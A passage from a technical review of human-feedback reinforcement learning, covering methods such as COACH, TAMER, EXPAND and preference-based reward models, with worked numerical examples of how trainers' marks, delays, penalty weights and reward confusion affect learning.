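Trainers also differ in what they mean by silence. Loftin and colleagues counted 125 trainers who usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, 93 who usually responded to both, 6 who mainly punished and 3 who rarely responded at all. If a trainer in the first group misjudges one action in five and rewards every action they think correct, silence follows 80% of wrong actions but only 20% of correct ones, so it is evidence that the action was wrong.

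Their program SABL uses this information. In an online game, people taught a dog to chase rats coming from twelve directions. The dog learned every direction in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% for a program that ignored silence and 19% for one that treated it as a reward of zero. In a second study, a version that also inferred each trainer's habits succeeded in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Both programs assume that feedback depends only on the latest situation and action, so if a trainer falls silent because the dog has already learned, the programs may treat the silence as criticism.

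A robot experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues shows how praise can discourage the action it was meant to reward. They compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that learns to predict the trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. The trainer first praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer praised it once. This single reward was smaller than the total from the earlier series of praise, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still, and the robot drove forward.

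In the same experiment, COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used teaching strategies that COACH supports, so we can't tell from the comparison how other people would do.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the first tests of Advise used a simulated trainer, and *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that a later study confirmed the approach with people. The 2021 survey also describes an experiment in which telling an agent what to do took less training time, gave better performance and was more pleasant for the trainer than criticising what it had done. Instructions may also be less affected by shifting standards, since "stop at the sign" does not depend on how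 the agent drove before.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main theoretical contribution of this research as the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

### Relevant to the action or to its value

A trainer's reason can stay relevant even when their judgement of an action changes. The stop sign is relevant both when the trainer praises slowing down and when they later criticise it. However, a feature can affect how much reward will follow without affecting which action is best. The following example is invented.

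An agent is in a corridor where a lamp shows whether a door ahead is locked. "Right" is the best action either way. The goal is 5 steps away if the door is open and 8 by a detour if it is locked. The agent receives a reward of 1 after that many steps and nothing before. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590 if the door is open and 0.9⁸ = 0.430 if it is locked. A trainer who explains why "right" is correct can truthfully mark the lamp as irrelevant.

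Suppose the developer turns this mark into an invariance penalty that forces the Q-values to ignore the lamp. If the door is locked half the time, the network learns the average, about 0.510, for both cases. The agent still goes right, so nobody watching it in the corridor would notice a problem.

One step earlier, the agent must choose between entering the corridor and taking an exit worth 0.45. It can also see the lamp at this step, and nobody has marked the lamp as irrelevant to this choice. But the target for entering is computed from the value in the corridor, and is now 0.9 × 0.510 = 0.459 whether the door is open or locked.

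| Door | True value of entering | Learned value of entering | Value of the exit | Best choice | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.531 | 0.459 | 0.45 | Enter | Enter |
| Locked | 0.387 | 0.459 | 0.45 | Exit | Enter |

When the door is locked, the agent chooses a corridor worth 0.387 over an option worth 0.45. The trainer's mark was correct, but the developer applied it to the wrong quantity, and bootstrapping spread the error to a state that the trainer never annotated. A classifier that only had to output "right" could have ignored the lamp without any loss.

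A weaker penalty does less harm. If the loss is the average squared error plus 0.1 times the squared difference between the two Q-values, the learned value in the corridor with a locked door is 0.453. The estimated value of entering is then 0.408, and the agent correctly takes the exit.

It is safer to apply the trainer's mark to the choice of action. A program with separate networks for the policy and the values can penalise only the policy network for responding to the lamp. Requiring the differences between Q-values to stay the same would be too strict, because they can change while the order of the actions stays the same. If going left first takes two extra steps, "right" is better by 0.112 with the door open and by 0.082 with it locked.

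Guan and colleagues apply their invariance penalty to the Q-values of all actions, so it could cause this kind of error. The risk is lower when the trainer marks everything that affects future reward. A developer could encourage this by asking separately what makes the action right and what makes the situation good or bad. The second question is harder because the trainer has to consider everything that may happen later.

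### Feedback that arrives late

MacGlashan and colleagues report that people typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more decisions before the trainer responded. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 8 metres between the shortest and longest of these delays. A pedestrian who caused the trainer's reaction may be visible at one end of that stretch and hidden at the other.

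COACH and TAMER differ in how they link feedback to the right moment. COACH assigns it to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier (6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, for the robot). It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of earlier actions that share the credit. With ordinary feedback, an action's share fell by 5% per step, so it halved in just under half a second. With a special, larger reward, the share fell by only 0.01% per step, which let the trainer reinforce a long sequence of actions at once. TAMER instead spread each judgement evenly over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier.

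The right delay depends on the trainer and the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep networks, used a delay of one step, or just over a second. Feedback sometimes comes before the action. Loftin and colleagues cite a study in which people rewarded an agent in anticipation of a good action. A method that assigns feedback only to past actions would credit whatever the agent had done before the reward.

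Applying a verdict to neighbouring frames often does little harm, because "brake" is usually right for many frames in a row, but applying an explanation this way is riskier. A box that surrounds the pedestrian in one frame may surround empty road half a second later, and a penalty would then train the network to ignore the pedestrian. Guan and colleagues apply each annotation to a window of earlier frames and use software to track the marked objects, which helps as long as the same objects matter throughout the window. A trainer who pauses a recording can mark the exact frame, but this takes more time and the feedback is no longer live.

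### A penalty weight that goes out of date

The effect of an explanation or invariance penalty depends on its size relative to the rest of the loss. Ross and colleagues recommended choosing its weight λ so that the label loss and the weighted penalty are about equal. In Q-learning, the main loss is often the squared difference between the estimate and the target, which was 0.8² = 0.64 and then 6.7² = 44.89 in the two updates at the start of this section. A weighted penalty equal to the first loss would be only about a seventieth of the second.

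As an agent improves, its returns may grow from around 1 to around 100. If its estimates are typically wrong by 10%, the squared error grows from 0.01 to 100, a ten-thousandfold increase. A penalty on where the network attends does not grow with the returns, so it would soon have almost no influence. A penalty on squared differences between Q-values could grow at the same rate as the main loss, while a penalty on unsquared differences would grow only a hundredfold. Late in training, the main loss can shrink as the estimates settle, and a penalty weight that was once too small may then be large enough to distort the values.

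Clipping rewards to a fixed range limits the problem. Guan and colleagues did this and used the same penalty weights for all tasks. But returns can still grow as the agent learns to collect more rewards, and clipping hides the difference between large and small rewards. A driving agent might then treat a scratched bumper and a serious crash as equally bad.

A developer could also divide the targets by a running estimate of their size, or adjust λ during training to keep the penalty at a constant share of the loss. An adjustable λ needs an upper limit, because the penalty is close to zero once the network ignores the marked features, and keeping its share constant would then increase λ indefinitely.

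## Marking relevant objects in deep Q-learning

Guan and colleagues brought people's visual explanations into this less stable kind of learning with EXPAND (explanation augmented feedback). The agent learns from rewards by deep Q-learning, while a trainer judges some of its actions and draws boxes around the objects that matter. The program then blurs the rest of the picture and trains the network to respond to the blurred version as it does to the original.

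### From a replay to a stored mark

The agent and the trainer work in a loop:

1. The agent plays four episodes and stores its experience as usual.
2. The program replays the latest episode as a video. The trainer presses one key for "good" and another for "bad", and can pause the video, change its speed or leave an action unjudged.
3. Software detects the objects in the picture and tracks them from frame to frame. The trainer removes the boxes around irrelevant objects and draws any that are missing.
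4. The program stores each judgement with its boxes, the state and the action.
5. At every training step, the network learns once from ordinary experience and once from the stored feedback.

Each query shows the latest episode, so the human marks objects in new states as the agent reaches them, much as the expert in DAgger labels the states the learner visits. The old marks stay in the store, so the network also keeps training on states that the agent may no longer visit.

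### The loss for a judgement

A judgement of "good" doesn't give the network a number to aim for. Guan and colleagues take it to mean that the action should have the highest Q-value in that state, and take "bad" to mean that it should not. For an action a in state s, the advantage loss is

good: max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

bad: Q(s, a) − (max Q(s, a′) − m) if a now has the highest Q-value, and 0 otherwise

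The maximum covers all actions if action a is good, and all actions except a if it is bad. The table shows the loss for three actions when the margin m is 0.1.

| Action | Q-value | Loss if marked good | Loss if marked bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Marking the first action bad gives a loss of 2.0 − (1.5 − 0.1) = 0.6. Training then lowers the first action's Q-value and raises the second action's. Marking the third action good gives a loss of 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. Marking the second or third action bad gives a loss of zero, because the agent would not have chosen it.

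Guan and colleagues set a margin of 0.05 to keep a bad action's Q-value clearly below that of the best alternative. Read literally, their formula does not do this. The loss drops to zero once the first action's Q-value falls to 1.49, because the action is then no longer the best, although the margin requires a value of 1.4. Until then, the margin only adds a constant to the loss, which does not affect the updates.

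If a trainer labels both slowing down and stopping "good", the loss for good actions can be zero for both only if they tie for the highest Q-value. In the earlier example their true values were 5 and 7, so the trainer's labels would push the network's estimates away from the values it learns from rewards.

### Blurring everything outside the boxes

Let x be the picture, G(x) a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is 1 for pixels inside a box and 0 elsewhere. The altered picture is

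φ(x) = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ G(x)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Pixels inside the boxes keep their values and all others take their blurred values.

The paper's formula swaps M and 1 − M, which would blur the boxes and leave the surroundings sharp. This appears to be a slip, because the text and the example picture both show blurred surroundings. An earlier version of the work, *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2020), uses the same formula to blur the relevant regions and reverses the mask to blur the irrelevant ones. The later paper seems to have kept the formula but left out the reversal.

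The program makes five altered copies of each annotated state by blurring its 84-by-84-pixel pictures with filters 5 or 11 pixels wide. Guan and colleagues chose blurring because it adds nothing new to the picture. Covering regions with black squares could mislead the agent in a game where a black square means something, as it does in one of their own tasks.

However, blurring can leave large objects visible. A five-pixel filter does not change the middle of an evenly shaded patch more than five pixels wide. If a large panel on the dashboard turns white whenever the car brakes, the network can still detect the panel in every blurred copy.

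EXPAND uses the copies in two ways. It applies the advantage loss to each copy as well as to the original, since an action that was bad in the original picture is still bad in the copy. It also adds an invariance penalty,

L_I = (1/g) Σᵢ (1/|A|) Σₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)|

where fᵢ(s) is the i-th altered copy, g is the number of copies and |A| is the number of actions. Suppose the Q-values are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 for the original picture and 1.7, 1.6 and 1.0 for a single copy. The differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the penalty is about 0.133.

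The combined feedback loss is

L_F = λ_A L_A + λ_I L_I

with λ_A = 1 and λ_I = 0.1. If the trainer marked the first action bad and m is 0.1, the advantage loss is 0.6 for the original and 1.7 − (1.6 − 0.1) = 0.2 for the copy. With the weights from the 2020 version, the total is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.133 = 0.813. The invariance penalty makes up less than 2% of this.

The penalty's weight is kept low because, as Guan and colleagues point out in the 2020 version, a network could bring the penalty to zero by giving every action the same Q-value in every state, which would make the network useless. A low weight also limits the damage in cases like the corridor lamp, where a feature affects the value of a state but not the choice of action.

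### Tests with a simulated trainer

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on their own taxi game, Pixel-Taxi, and on four Atari games, with five training runs per method. In Pixel-Taxi, the agent has to pick up the right passenger, shown as one of several coloured dots, and drive to a black square. An already trained agent, rather than a person, judged the actions, and hand-written rules drew boxes around the relevant objects.

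One comparison method, DQN-Feedback, is EXPAND without the boxes, so it learns only from rewards and judgements. The other, DQN-TAMER, combines rewards with a learned prediction of the trainer's feedback.

| Task | Objects boxed | Result for EXPAND |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi | Taxi, right passenger, destination | Near-optimal play with about 35% fewer samples |
| Pong | Ball and both paddles | Near-optimal play with about 35% fewer samples |
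| Enduro, 1,000 steps | Player's car, lanes, cars ahead | Score above 60 after 80,000 samples, against 120,000 for DQN-TAMER |
| Asterix | Player, nearby targets and enemies | Much higher score than DQN-TAMER |
| Montezuma's Revenge, first room | Player and nearby objects such as the key or a ladder | Higher score than DQN-TAMER, but about the same as DQN-Feedback |

The reported savings in experience and in feedback are a single measurement, because the program requests feedback at fixed intervals. An agent that needs a third less experience therefore needs about a third less feedback.

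These tests cover only one of the two uses of an explanation, learning from fewer examples. None of the games had a planted confound, and the agents played the same games they had trained on.

In an ablation, Guan and colleagues removed one use of the blurred copies at a time. The agent learned faster than DQN-Feedback when it used either the extra advantage loss or the invariance penalty, and fastest when it used both. Making 12 copies instead of 5 helped only slightly.

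The researchers also tried blurring the whole picture and cropping it at random, instead of blurring only the area outside the boxes. Neither helped, and in some tasks they made learning worse. This is good evidence that the objects in the boxes should stay sharp. But blurring the whole picture also blurs the ball in Pong, so this result doesn't show how accurate the boxes must be. The researchers would need to test that with boxes of the same size in the wrong places, much as Shrestha and colleagues scrambled human scores for visual question answering.

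The 2020 version includes a more direct check of what the network relied on. The researchers measured how strongly the boxed objects affected the agent's choices and found that this influence rose earlier in training with EXPAND. They add that a higher score on this measure does not guarantee better play.

### Thirty minutes with a human trainer

Three graduate students then trained agents in Enduro, with three runs per method. They gave feedback every ten episodes in sessions of about five minutes, and no run took more than 30 minutes of a trainer's time. Trainers averaged 2,405 judgements per run when they only judged actions and 2,026, or 16% fewer, when they also marked objects. EXPAND still did clearly better than DQN-Feedback for the same amount of human time.

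That is a much smaller increase in time than in the film review study, where highlighting roughly doubled the time per document. Enduro suits the method because the software boxes all the lanes and cars, and the trainer only has to deselect the irrelevant ones. The trainers produced more than one explanation per second, which would be impossible if they had to draw each box. Explanations would take far longer in a game whose objects the software can't detect.

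The simulated trainers also gave much more feedback than these students. In the 2020 version, the agent needed around 30,000 annotated judgements to learn Pixel-Taxi and nearly 40,000 to learn Pong. At the students' rate, giving that many would take about seven hours for Pixel-Taxi and ten for Pong.

The result is encouraging, but three runs in one game don't show how much trainers differ or how people without a technical background would do. The method also assumes that the relevant objects stay the same for 1.8 seconds, because the program applies each judgement and its boxes to all frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds before the key press. Trainers can reduce this problem by slowing the replay, so that the window covers less of the game.

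Tracking software can follow a moving object but can't detect when the object stops being relevant. The four annotators in *ActGaze* (2026) marked what a robot needed to see at each step of a task. They marked a part while the robot was picking it up, then marked the opening once the robot began to insert the part. If a trainer pressed the key just after such a change, EXPAND would blur the part in frames where the robot still needed to see it.

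### Two methods adapted from imitation and classification

Guan and colleagues also tested two existing ways of using marks, with the same rewards, judgements and boxes.

Ex-AGIL adapts AGIL, which darkens the parts of an image that a demonstrator ignored. A separate network learns to predict where the trainer would draw boxes, and the agent receives an image masked according to this prediction. Ex-AGIL did better than DQN-Feedback in Pong but worse in the other four tasks. The researchers suggest that the predictions fail in unfamiliar states. They also note that the explanations affect the policy network only through the mask.

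Attention-Align is closer to the explanation penalties for classifiers. It uses an attention module from *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019). The module lets only some features through to the later layers and produces a saliency map. An extra loss term is the average squared difference between this map and the trainer's boxes. Attention-Align did not learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks.

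This is striking because DQN-Feedback learned to play Pong without any explanations. Guan and colleagues suggest that predicting the boxes conflicts with the search for reward, and that alignment losses may not suit deep reinforcement learning because it is so unstable. In their conference slides, they make the stronger claim that existing ways of using saliency in classifiers are "not suitable" for such systems.

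The experiment doesn't establish that. An agent given useless explanations should perform about as well as one given none, so a complete failure suggests that something disrupted the agent's learning. Instability is one possible cause, but there are at least two others.

The weight of the alignment loss may have been too high. The researchers set it to 0.1, following earlier work on classifiers. If the saliency map starts at 0.5 everywhere, its average squared difference from any set of boxes is 0.25, which adds 0.025 to the loss after weighting. A Q-value that is wrong by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, errors of this size are plausible early in training, and matching the boxes would then reduce the loss more than correcting the Q-values. In the robot experiment by Pani and colleagues, raising the weight of a similar term from 0.001 to 0.01 turned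 a large improvement into a small decline.

The attention module could also be the cause. It controls which features reach the rest of the network, so a poor map can remove information that the agent needs. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the module and varying the weight, starting from zero. The module would be the cause if the agent failed even at zero, and the weight would be the cause if the agent learned at 0.001 but not at 0.1.

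Gaze alignment worked in GABRIL, which uses a similar loss term but learns from demonstrations with fixed labels. This contrast fits Guan and colleagues' explanation. But GABRIL also has no module that blocks features, and its maps come from gaze instead of boxes, so the two experiments do not show how much of the difference is due to moving targets. Guan and colleagues did not test the original penalty on input gradients, so the failure of Attention-Align does not show how that penalty would perform.

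### Masks and extra channels

Later experiments suggest that the effect of human attention depends heavily on how it enters the network. In *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024), annotators looked at a few pictures and clicked on the relevant parts, such as a drawer handle. A separate network learned from these clicks to produce a relevance map for any picture. The agent then learned four simulated robot-arm tasks from rewards, with bootstrapped targets.

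| What the agent received | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 0.46 |
| Relevance map only | 0.05 |
| Picture masked by the map | 0.36 |
| Picture with the map as an extra channel | 0.58 |

Masking made the agent worse, as it did in most of the Ex-AGIL tests, but adding the map as an extra channel made it better. Masking with a wrong map destroys information, whereas the agent can learn to ignore an extra channel. Part of Ex-AGIL's poor results may therefore have come from masking rather than poor predictions. There were only three runs per task, however, and more than half of the gain came from one task, opening a drawer, where results without the map varied widely between runs.

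Liang and colleagues also tried a saliency network trained on ordinary photographs, without their annotators' clicks. It reliably found the robot arm but missed the drawer handle and the goal. Annotators marked only ten frames per task for the real robot, far fewer than EXPAND requires. The robot learned from demonstrations, and its successes rose from 14 to 27 out of 40 attempts.

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, obtained masks without asking anyone to mark anything. They trained a network on recordings of people playing six Atari games, and required it to predict each player's next action from as few features as possible. The features it kept became a mask for a deep Q-learning agent, which saw only 16% of the original features. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the same agent without a mask scores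 1, the results were:

| Mask | Average score |
|---|---|
| Features that predict human actions | 1.10 |
| The reverse of that mask | 0.68 |
| Where people would look, predicted from eye tracking | 0.52 |

The 10% gain was not statistically significant, with three runs per game, but deep Q-learning could still learn with a strict mask based on human play. The attention network in that experiment had finished training before the agent began, whereas the one in Ex-AGIL kept changing while the agent learned, so the agent's input shifted along with its targets. This shifting input could be another reason for Ex-AGIL's failures.

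The gaze mask did even worse than the reversed one. In Space Invaders, the predicted gaze falls mainly on the attacking aliens, not on the player's cannon. A person can keep track of the cannon without looking at it, but the mask hides it from the agent. A trainer who boxes objects can include the cannon, which is an advantage of deliberate marks over gaze. Krauss and Yairi caution that softer ways of using gaze may work better than an all-or-nothing mask.

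### Finding the relevant pixels automatically

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data, and most researchers in visual reinforcement learning do it without human marks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls augmentation context-agnostic if it treats all pixels alike and context-aware if it protects the relevant ones. Among context-aware methods, it lists EXPAND as the example that relies on people and TLDA as the automatic one.

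The survey also explains why strong alterations can destabilise Q-learning. They cause large errors in the estimated Q-values, and if altered pictures enter the bootstrapped targets, the errors spread. A method called SVEA avoids this by computing the target y only from unaltered pictures and then minimising

α(Q(s, a) − y)² + β(Q(f(s), a) − y)²

where f(s) is the altered picture and α and β are weights. EXPAND has a similar safeguard, because the blurred copies appear only in the feedback loss. This may help explain why it was more stable than Attention-Align. It can't be the whole explanation for EXPAND's success, though, since the versions that blurred or cropped the whole picture altered the same annotated states and still failed.

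TLDA changes parts of the image and measures how much the agent's output changes. It then preserves the parts with the largest effect and alters the rest. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes the gradient of the Q-value with respect to each pixel, keeps the pixels with the largest gradients and masks the rest.

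These methods save the trainer's time, but they find what the agent relies on now, which may not be what it should rely on. If a driving agent has learned to brake when the dashboard light is on, the light has a large effect on its output, so TLDA would protect the light and alter the stop sign, which could strengthen the mistake. A trainer's box around the stop sign would have the opposite effect. Estimating relevance automatically is therefore a reasonable substitute for a trainer's annotations when the aim is to save samples or cope with new backgrounds, but not when the agent has already learned to rely on a confound.

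*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured how well agents' attention matched the relevant regions when videos replaced the usual backgrounds. The paper's method, SCPL, reached an AUC of 0.908, while SVEA reached 0.833. As with the chest X-rays, a better match doesn't by itself show that an agent makes better decisions.

According to *DeGuV* (2025), augmentation lowers sample efficiency because it gives the network a wider range of inputs to learn, whereas EXPAND reported an improvement. One difference is that EXPAND alters only the annotated states. Its goal also differs, since most of this research aims for agents that still work when the scenery changes. A single kind of alteration may be too narrow for that purpose. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026)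 argues for combining several kinds to make the network robust to more visual changes.

### Stronger alterations in 2026

*Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) keeps EXPAND's division between relevant and irrelevant regions but replaces the blur with complex fractal textures. A person marks the relevant region in the first frame of each robot demonstration. Software then tracks that region through the remaining frames and lays the textures over everything else. Unlike a blur, the textures also disrupt large, evenly shaded areas. However, the robot learns from demonstrations, so its training targets are fixed.

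*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune models that control a robot from camera images and instructions. One loss term, much like EXPAND's invariance penalty, trains the model to respond the same way when a program removes distracting objects and replaces the background. Another trains it to respond differently when the program changes something relevant to the task. This second term penalizes a model that ignores everything, a failure that Guan and colleagues could only discourage with a low weight.

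The masks in that work come from the simulator, which tracks every object's position. For real scenes, the paper suggests using an existing image segmentation program. Such a program can outline a cup, but someone still has to decide whether the cup matters. None of these later studies repeats the EXPAND experiments or compares a trainer's boxes with automatically detected relevance on the same tasks, so it remains unknown how much advantage human marks give in deep Q-learning.

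## Reasons attached to preferences between behaviours

Because Q-learning's targets change during training, a developer can apply a trainer's marks to a separate reward model instead. The trainer compares pairs of behaviours, the reward model learns to predict the trainer's choices, and the agent learns from the model's scores. The trainer can also give a reason for each choice, such as the feature that made one behaviour better or the moment when the other went wrong.

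### Scoring behaviour from comparisons

Suppose the trainer watches two recorded drives, A and B, and prefers A. The reward model gives every step a score, and R(A) is the sum of the scores in drive A. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two totals into the probability that the trainer prefers A:

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If drive A's total is 2 higher than drive B's, the probability that the trainer chooses A is 0.88. The loss is binary cross-entropy, so it is 0.13 if the trainer chose A and 2.13 if the trainer chose B.

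Comparisons restore fixed labels, because once the trainer has preferred drive A, that label stays the same even if the reward model or the agent changes. If the developer draws all the pairs from one pool of recordings, the data are also independent, so penalties and altered examples can work on a reward model much as they do on a classifier.

The agent itself may still learn from bootstrapped targets, and its rewards can also change. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) builds on PEBBLE, which collects new comparisons during training. Each time the reward model changes, the program updates the rewards in the agent's stored experience. A developer can avoid these updates by training the reward model first and then freezing it, but the frozen model can't learn from the agent's later behaviour.

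Comparisons also leave much of the reward function undetermined. Moving a point of reward from one step of a drive to another changes neither the total nor the loss. A reason can show which step or feature should get the point.

### When the policy leaves the recordings

A reward model's test accuracy measures how accurately it scores behaviour like that in the recordings. An agent that learns from the model's scores will change its behaviour to raise them, and may do things that no recording contains.

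In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the damage from causal confusion in three simulated robot tasks. They generated recordings by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, and used the known true reward to pick the better recording in each pair. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons.

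| Task | Reward model's test accuracy (%) | Success after training on the learned reward (%) | Success after training on the true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so the agents had not simply failed to learn. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 on average and the good one 124.

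The feeding task shows how this can happen. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's position, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true aim is to make the distance |d| small, but the reward model learned to favour lower values of d. The positions in this table are invented.

| Where the spoon ends | Score for a small distance | Score for a small d |
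|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | 20 |

The two rules rank every pair of movements that end in front of the mouth the same way, so comparing such movements cannot show which rule is right. But under the wrong rule, the robot scores highest by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion, which is causal confusion that arises when a model learns a reward. The dashboard light could also cause it. If the better recorded drives contain more braking, the reward model may learn to assign high reward when the light is on, and the agent could then score highly by never releasing the brake.

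Tien and colleagues also examined features that have no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's actions, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds. The agent performed far better when the researchers removed these extra inputs, and it performed worse the more of them they kept. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did little to reveal the problem, as some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced poor policies.

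Removing an input has the same effect as correctly marking it irrelevant and having the model ignore it completely. The reaching experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate marks could help, although no person supplied any. In the feeding task, a mark would not have been enough, because both rules use the spoon's position. A trainer would rightly mark it as relevant, but that would not distinguish the two rules.

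### Comparing features as well as behaviours

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks the trainer for two kinds of reason. In its example of choosing mushrooms to pick, the person first says which mushroom is better, then says which has the better colour, smell and so on, and finally describes the features that mattered for the choice.

The reward for a mushroom a is a weighted sum over its features,

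R(a) = Σⱼ θⱼ Rⱼ(aⱼ)

where aⱼ is the value of feature j, Rⱼ is the score for that value and θⱼ is the feature's weight. The comparison loss is the Bradley–Terry loss for whole mushrooms. The feature loss uses the same formula for one feature at a time. If the person prefers the value aⱼ to bⱼ, it adds

−log [exp Rⱼ(aⱼ) / (exp Rⱼ(aⱼ) + exp Rⱼ(bⱼ))]

Training minimises (1 − β) times the comparison loss plus β times the feature loss. The researchers found that a β of 0.5 consistently worked best.

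The paper's example has two mushrooms with two features each, ⟨0, 1⟩ and ⟨10, 2⟩. The person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ because of its first feature, which might be the amount of poison. The feature loss for poison is 0.13 if the model scores the poison levels 0 and 10 as 0 and −2, and 0.69 if it scores them equally. Minimizing this loss trains the model to treat less poison as better. The loss does not include the weight θⱼ, so it can't train the model on how much poison matters compared with other features.

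The person's description helps with that. Peng and colleagues assume that any feature the person leaves out was irrelevant to the choice. They swap that feature's values between the two mushrooms and keep the preference, so ⟨0, 2⟩ should also be preferred to ⟨10, 1⟩. For classifiers, CAIPI similarly changes an irrelevant feature and keeps the label.

The next table compares two invented rewards, each a weighted sum of the values. The lead is the preferred mushroom's score minus the other's.

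| Weights on the two features | Lead, original pair | Loss | Lead, swapped pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 and 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 0 and −2 | 2 | 0.13 | −2 | 2.13 |

Both rewards fit the original comparison equally well, although the second ignores the poison. The swapped pair distinguishes them. In general, with weights w₁ and w₂, the two leads are −10w₁ − w₂ and −10w₁ + w₂. A nonzero w₂ lengthens one lead and shortens the other by the same amount. Shortening one lead raises the loss more than lengthening the other lowers it, so for any given w₁ the total loss is lowest when w₂ is zero.

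A single description can produce many new pairs. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions one, the program can swap one or more of the other five in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways.

Peng and colleagues chose to swap the values of an unmentioned feature, which is more cautious than replacing them with any possible value. Suppose two drives both kept to 50 kilometres an hour, and the trainer preferred the one that stopped at the sign. Swapping the speeds changes nothing because they are equal. With arbitrary replacements, the program might give the preferred drive a speed of 150 and still label it better.

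Even a cautious swap can distort what the model learns when people give only their main reason. Someone who rejects a mushroom as poisonous may also care a little about its smell. The preference label on the swapped pair would still be correct, since poison outweighs smell, but training on it would push the model's weight on smell towards zero.

### Mushrooms and flights

In the main experiment, each mushroom had six features with three possible values. A program answered the questions using true rewards that depended on one, three or all six features. The researchers measured the probability that the learned reward gave to the truly best option, and repeated each test with five random seeds. Combining feature preferences with swaps gave an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than either alone, and comparisons without reasons did worst. The advantage was largest when few features mattered,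 which makes sense because there were more irrelevant features to swap.

The second experiment used 20 randomly chosen rewards for flights with eight features, such as price and number of stops. People had written descriptions such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops" for these rewards in an earlier study. GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. The method again needed fewer comparisons than training without reasons, even though the descriptions were often untidy.

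Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online, 12 for each type of question, and asked each of them 30 questions about mushrooms. Their answers gave the same ranking of methods, with the clearest gains when few features mattered. But the participants had scorecards showing how much each feature was worth, so the study shows that people can report reasons they have just been given. People judging by their own taste would first have to work out their reasons.

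Participants who chose between mushrooms and also compared every feature reported more frustration (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03) than those who only chose. Participants who did both and also wrote descriptions showed neither effect (p = 0.19 and 0.41). It is hard to see why adding a task would make the work easier, and with 12 different people in each group, the difference may be chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that giving reasons places no extra burden on the trainer.

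All these experiments are contextual bandits, in which the learner chooses once from the available options and its choice does not affect what comes next. They involve no long-term planning, and a policy cannot reach states that the trainer never saw. The problem Tien and colleagues described therefore had little chance to appear.

The method also assumes that the total reward is the sum of separate rewards for each feature. Peng and colleagues give an example where this fails: someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't care about bounciness, colour or size as such. In driving, the value of one feature often depends on others. Going faster may be better on an empty road and much worse near a school, so a trainer asked whether they prefer the speed of drive A or drive B has no single answer. Swapping features between drives can also produce impossible behaviour, such as a drive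 that covers the same route at half the speed in the same time.

### Naming the feature that mattered

Asking for a feature along with a preference is an older idea. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive through a scene. Each person chose one and named the feature most responsible for the choice, such as speed or distance from other cars.

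The answer does not enter a training loss. Instead, the program keeps a probability for each possible set of weights θ and updates it by Bayes' rule. It assumes that a person names feature f with probability

P(f | θ) = exp(β θ_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β θᵢ |ΔΦᵢ|)

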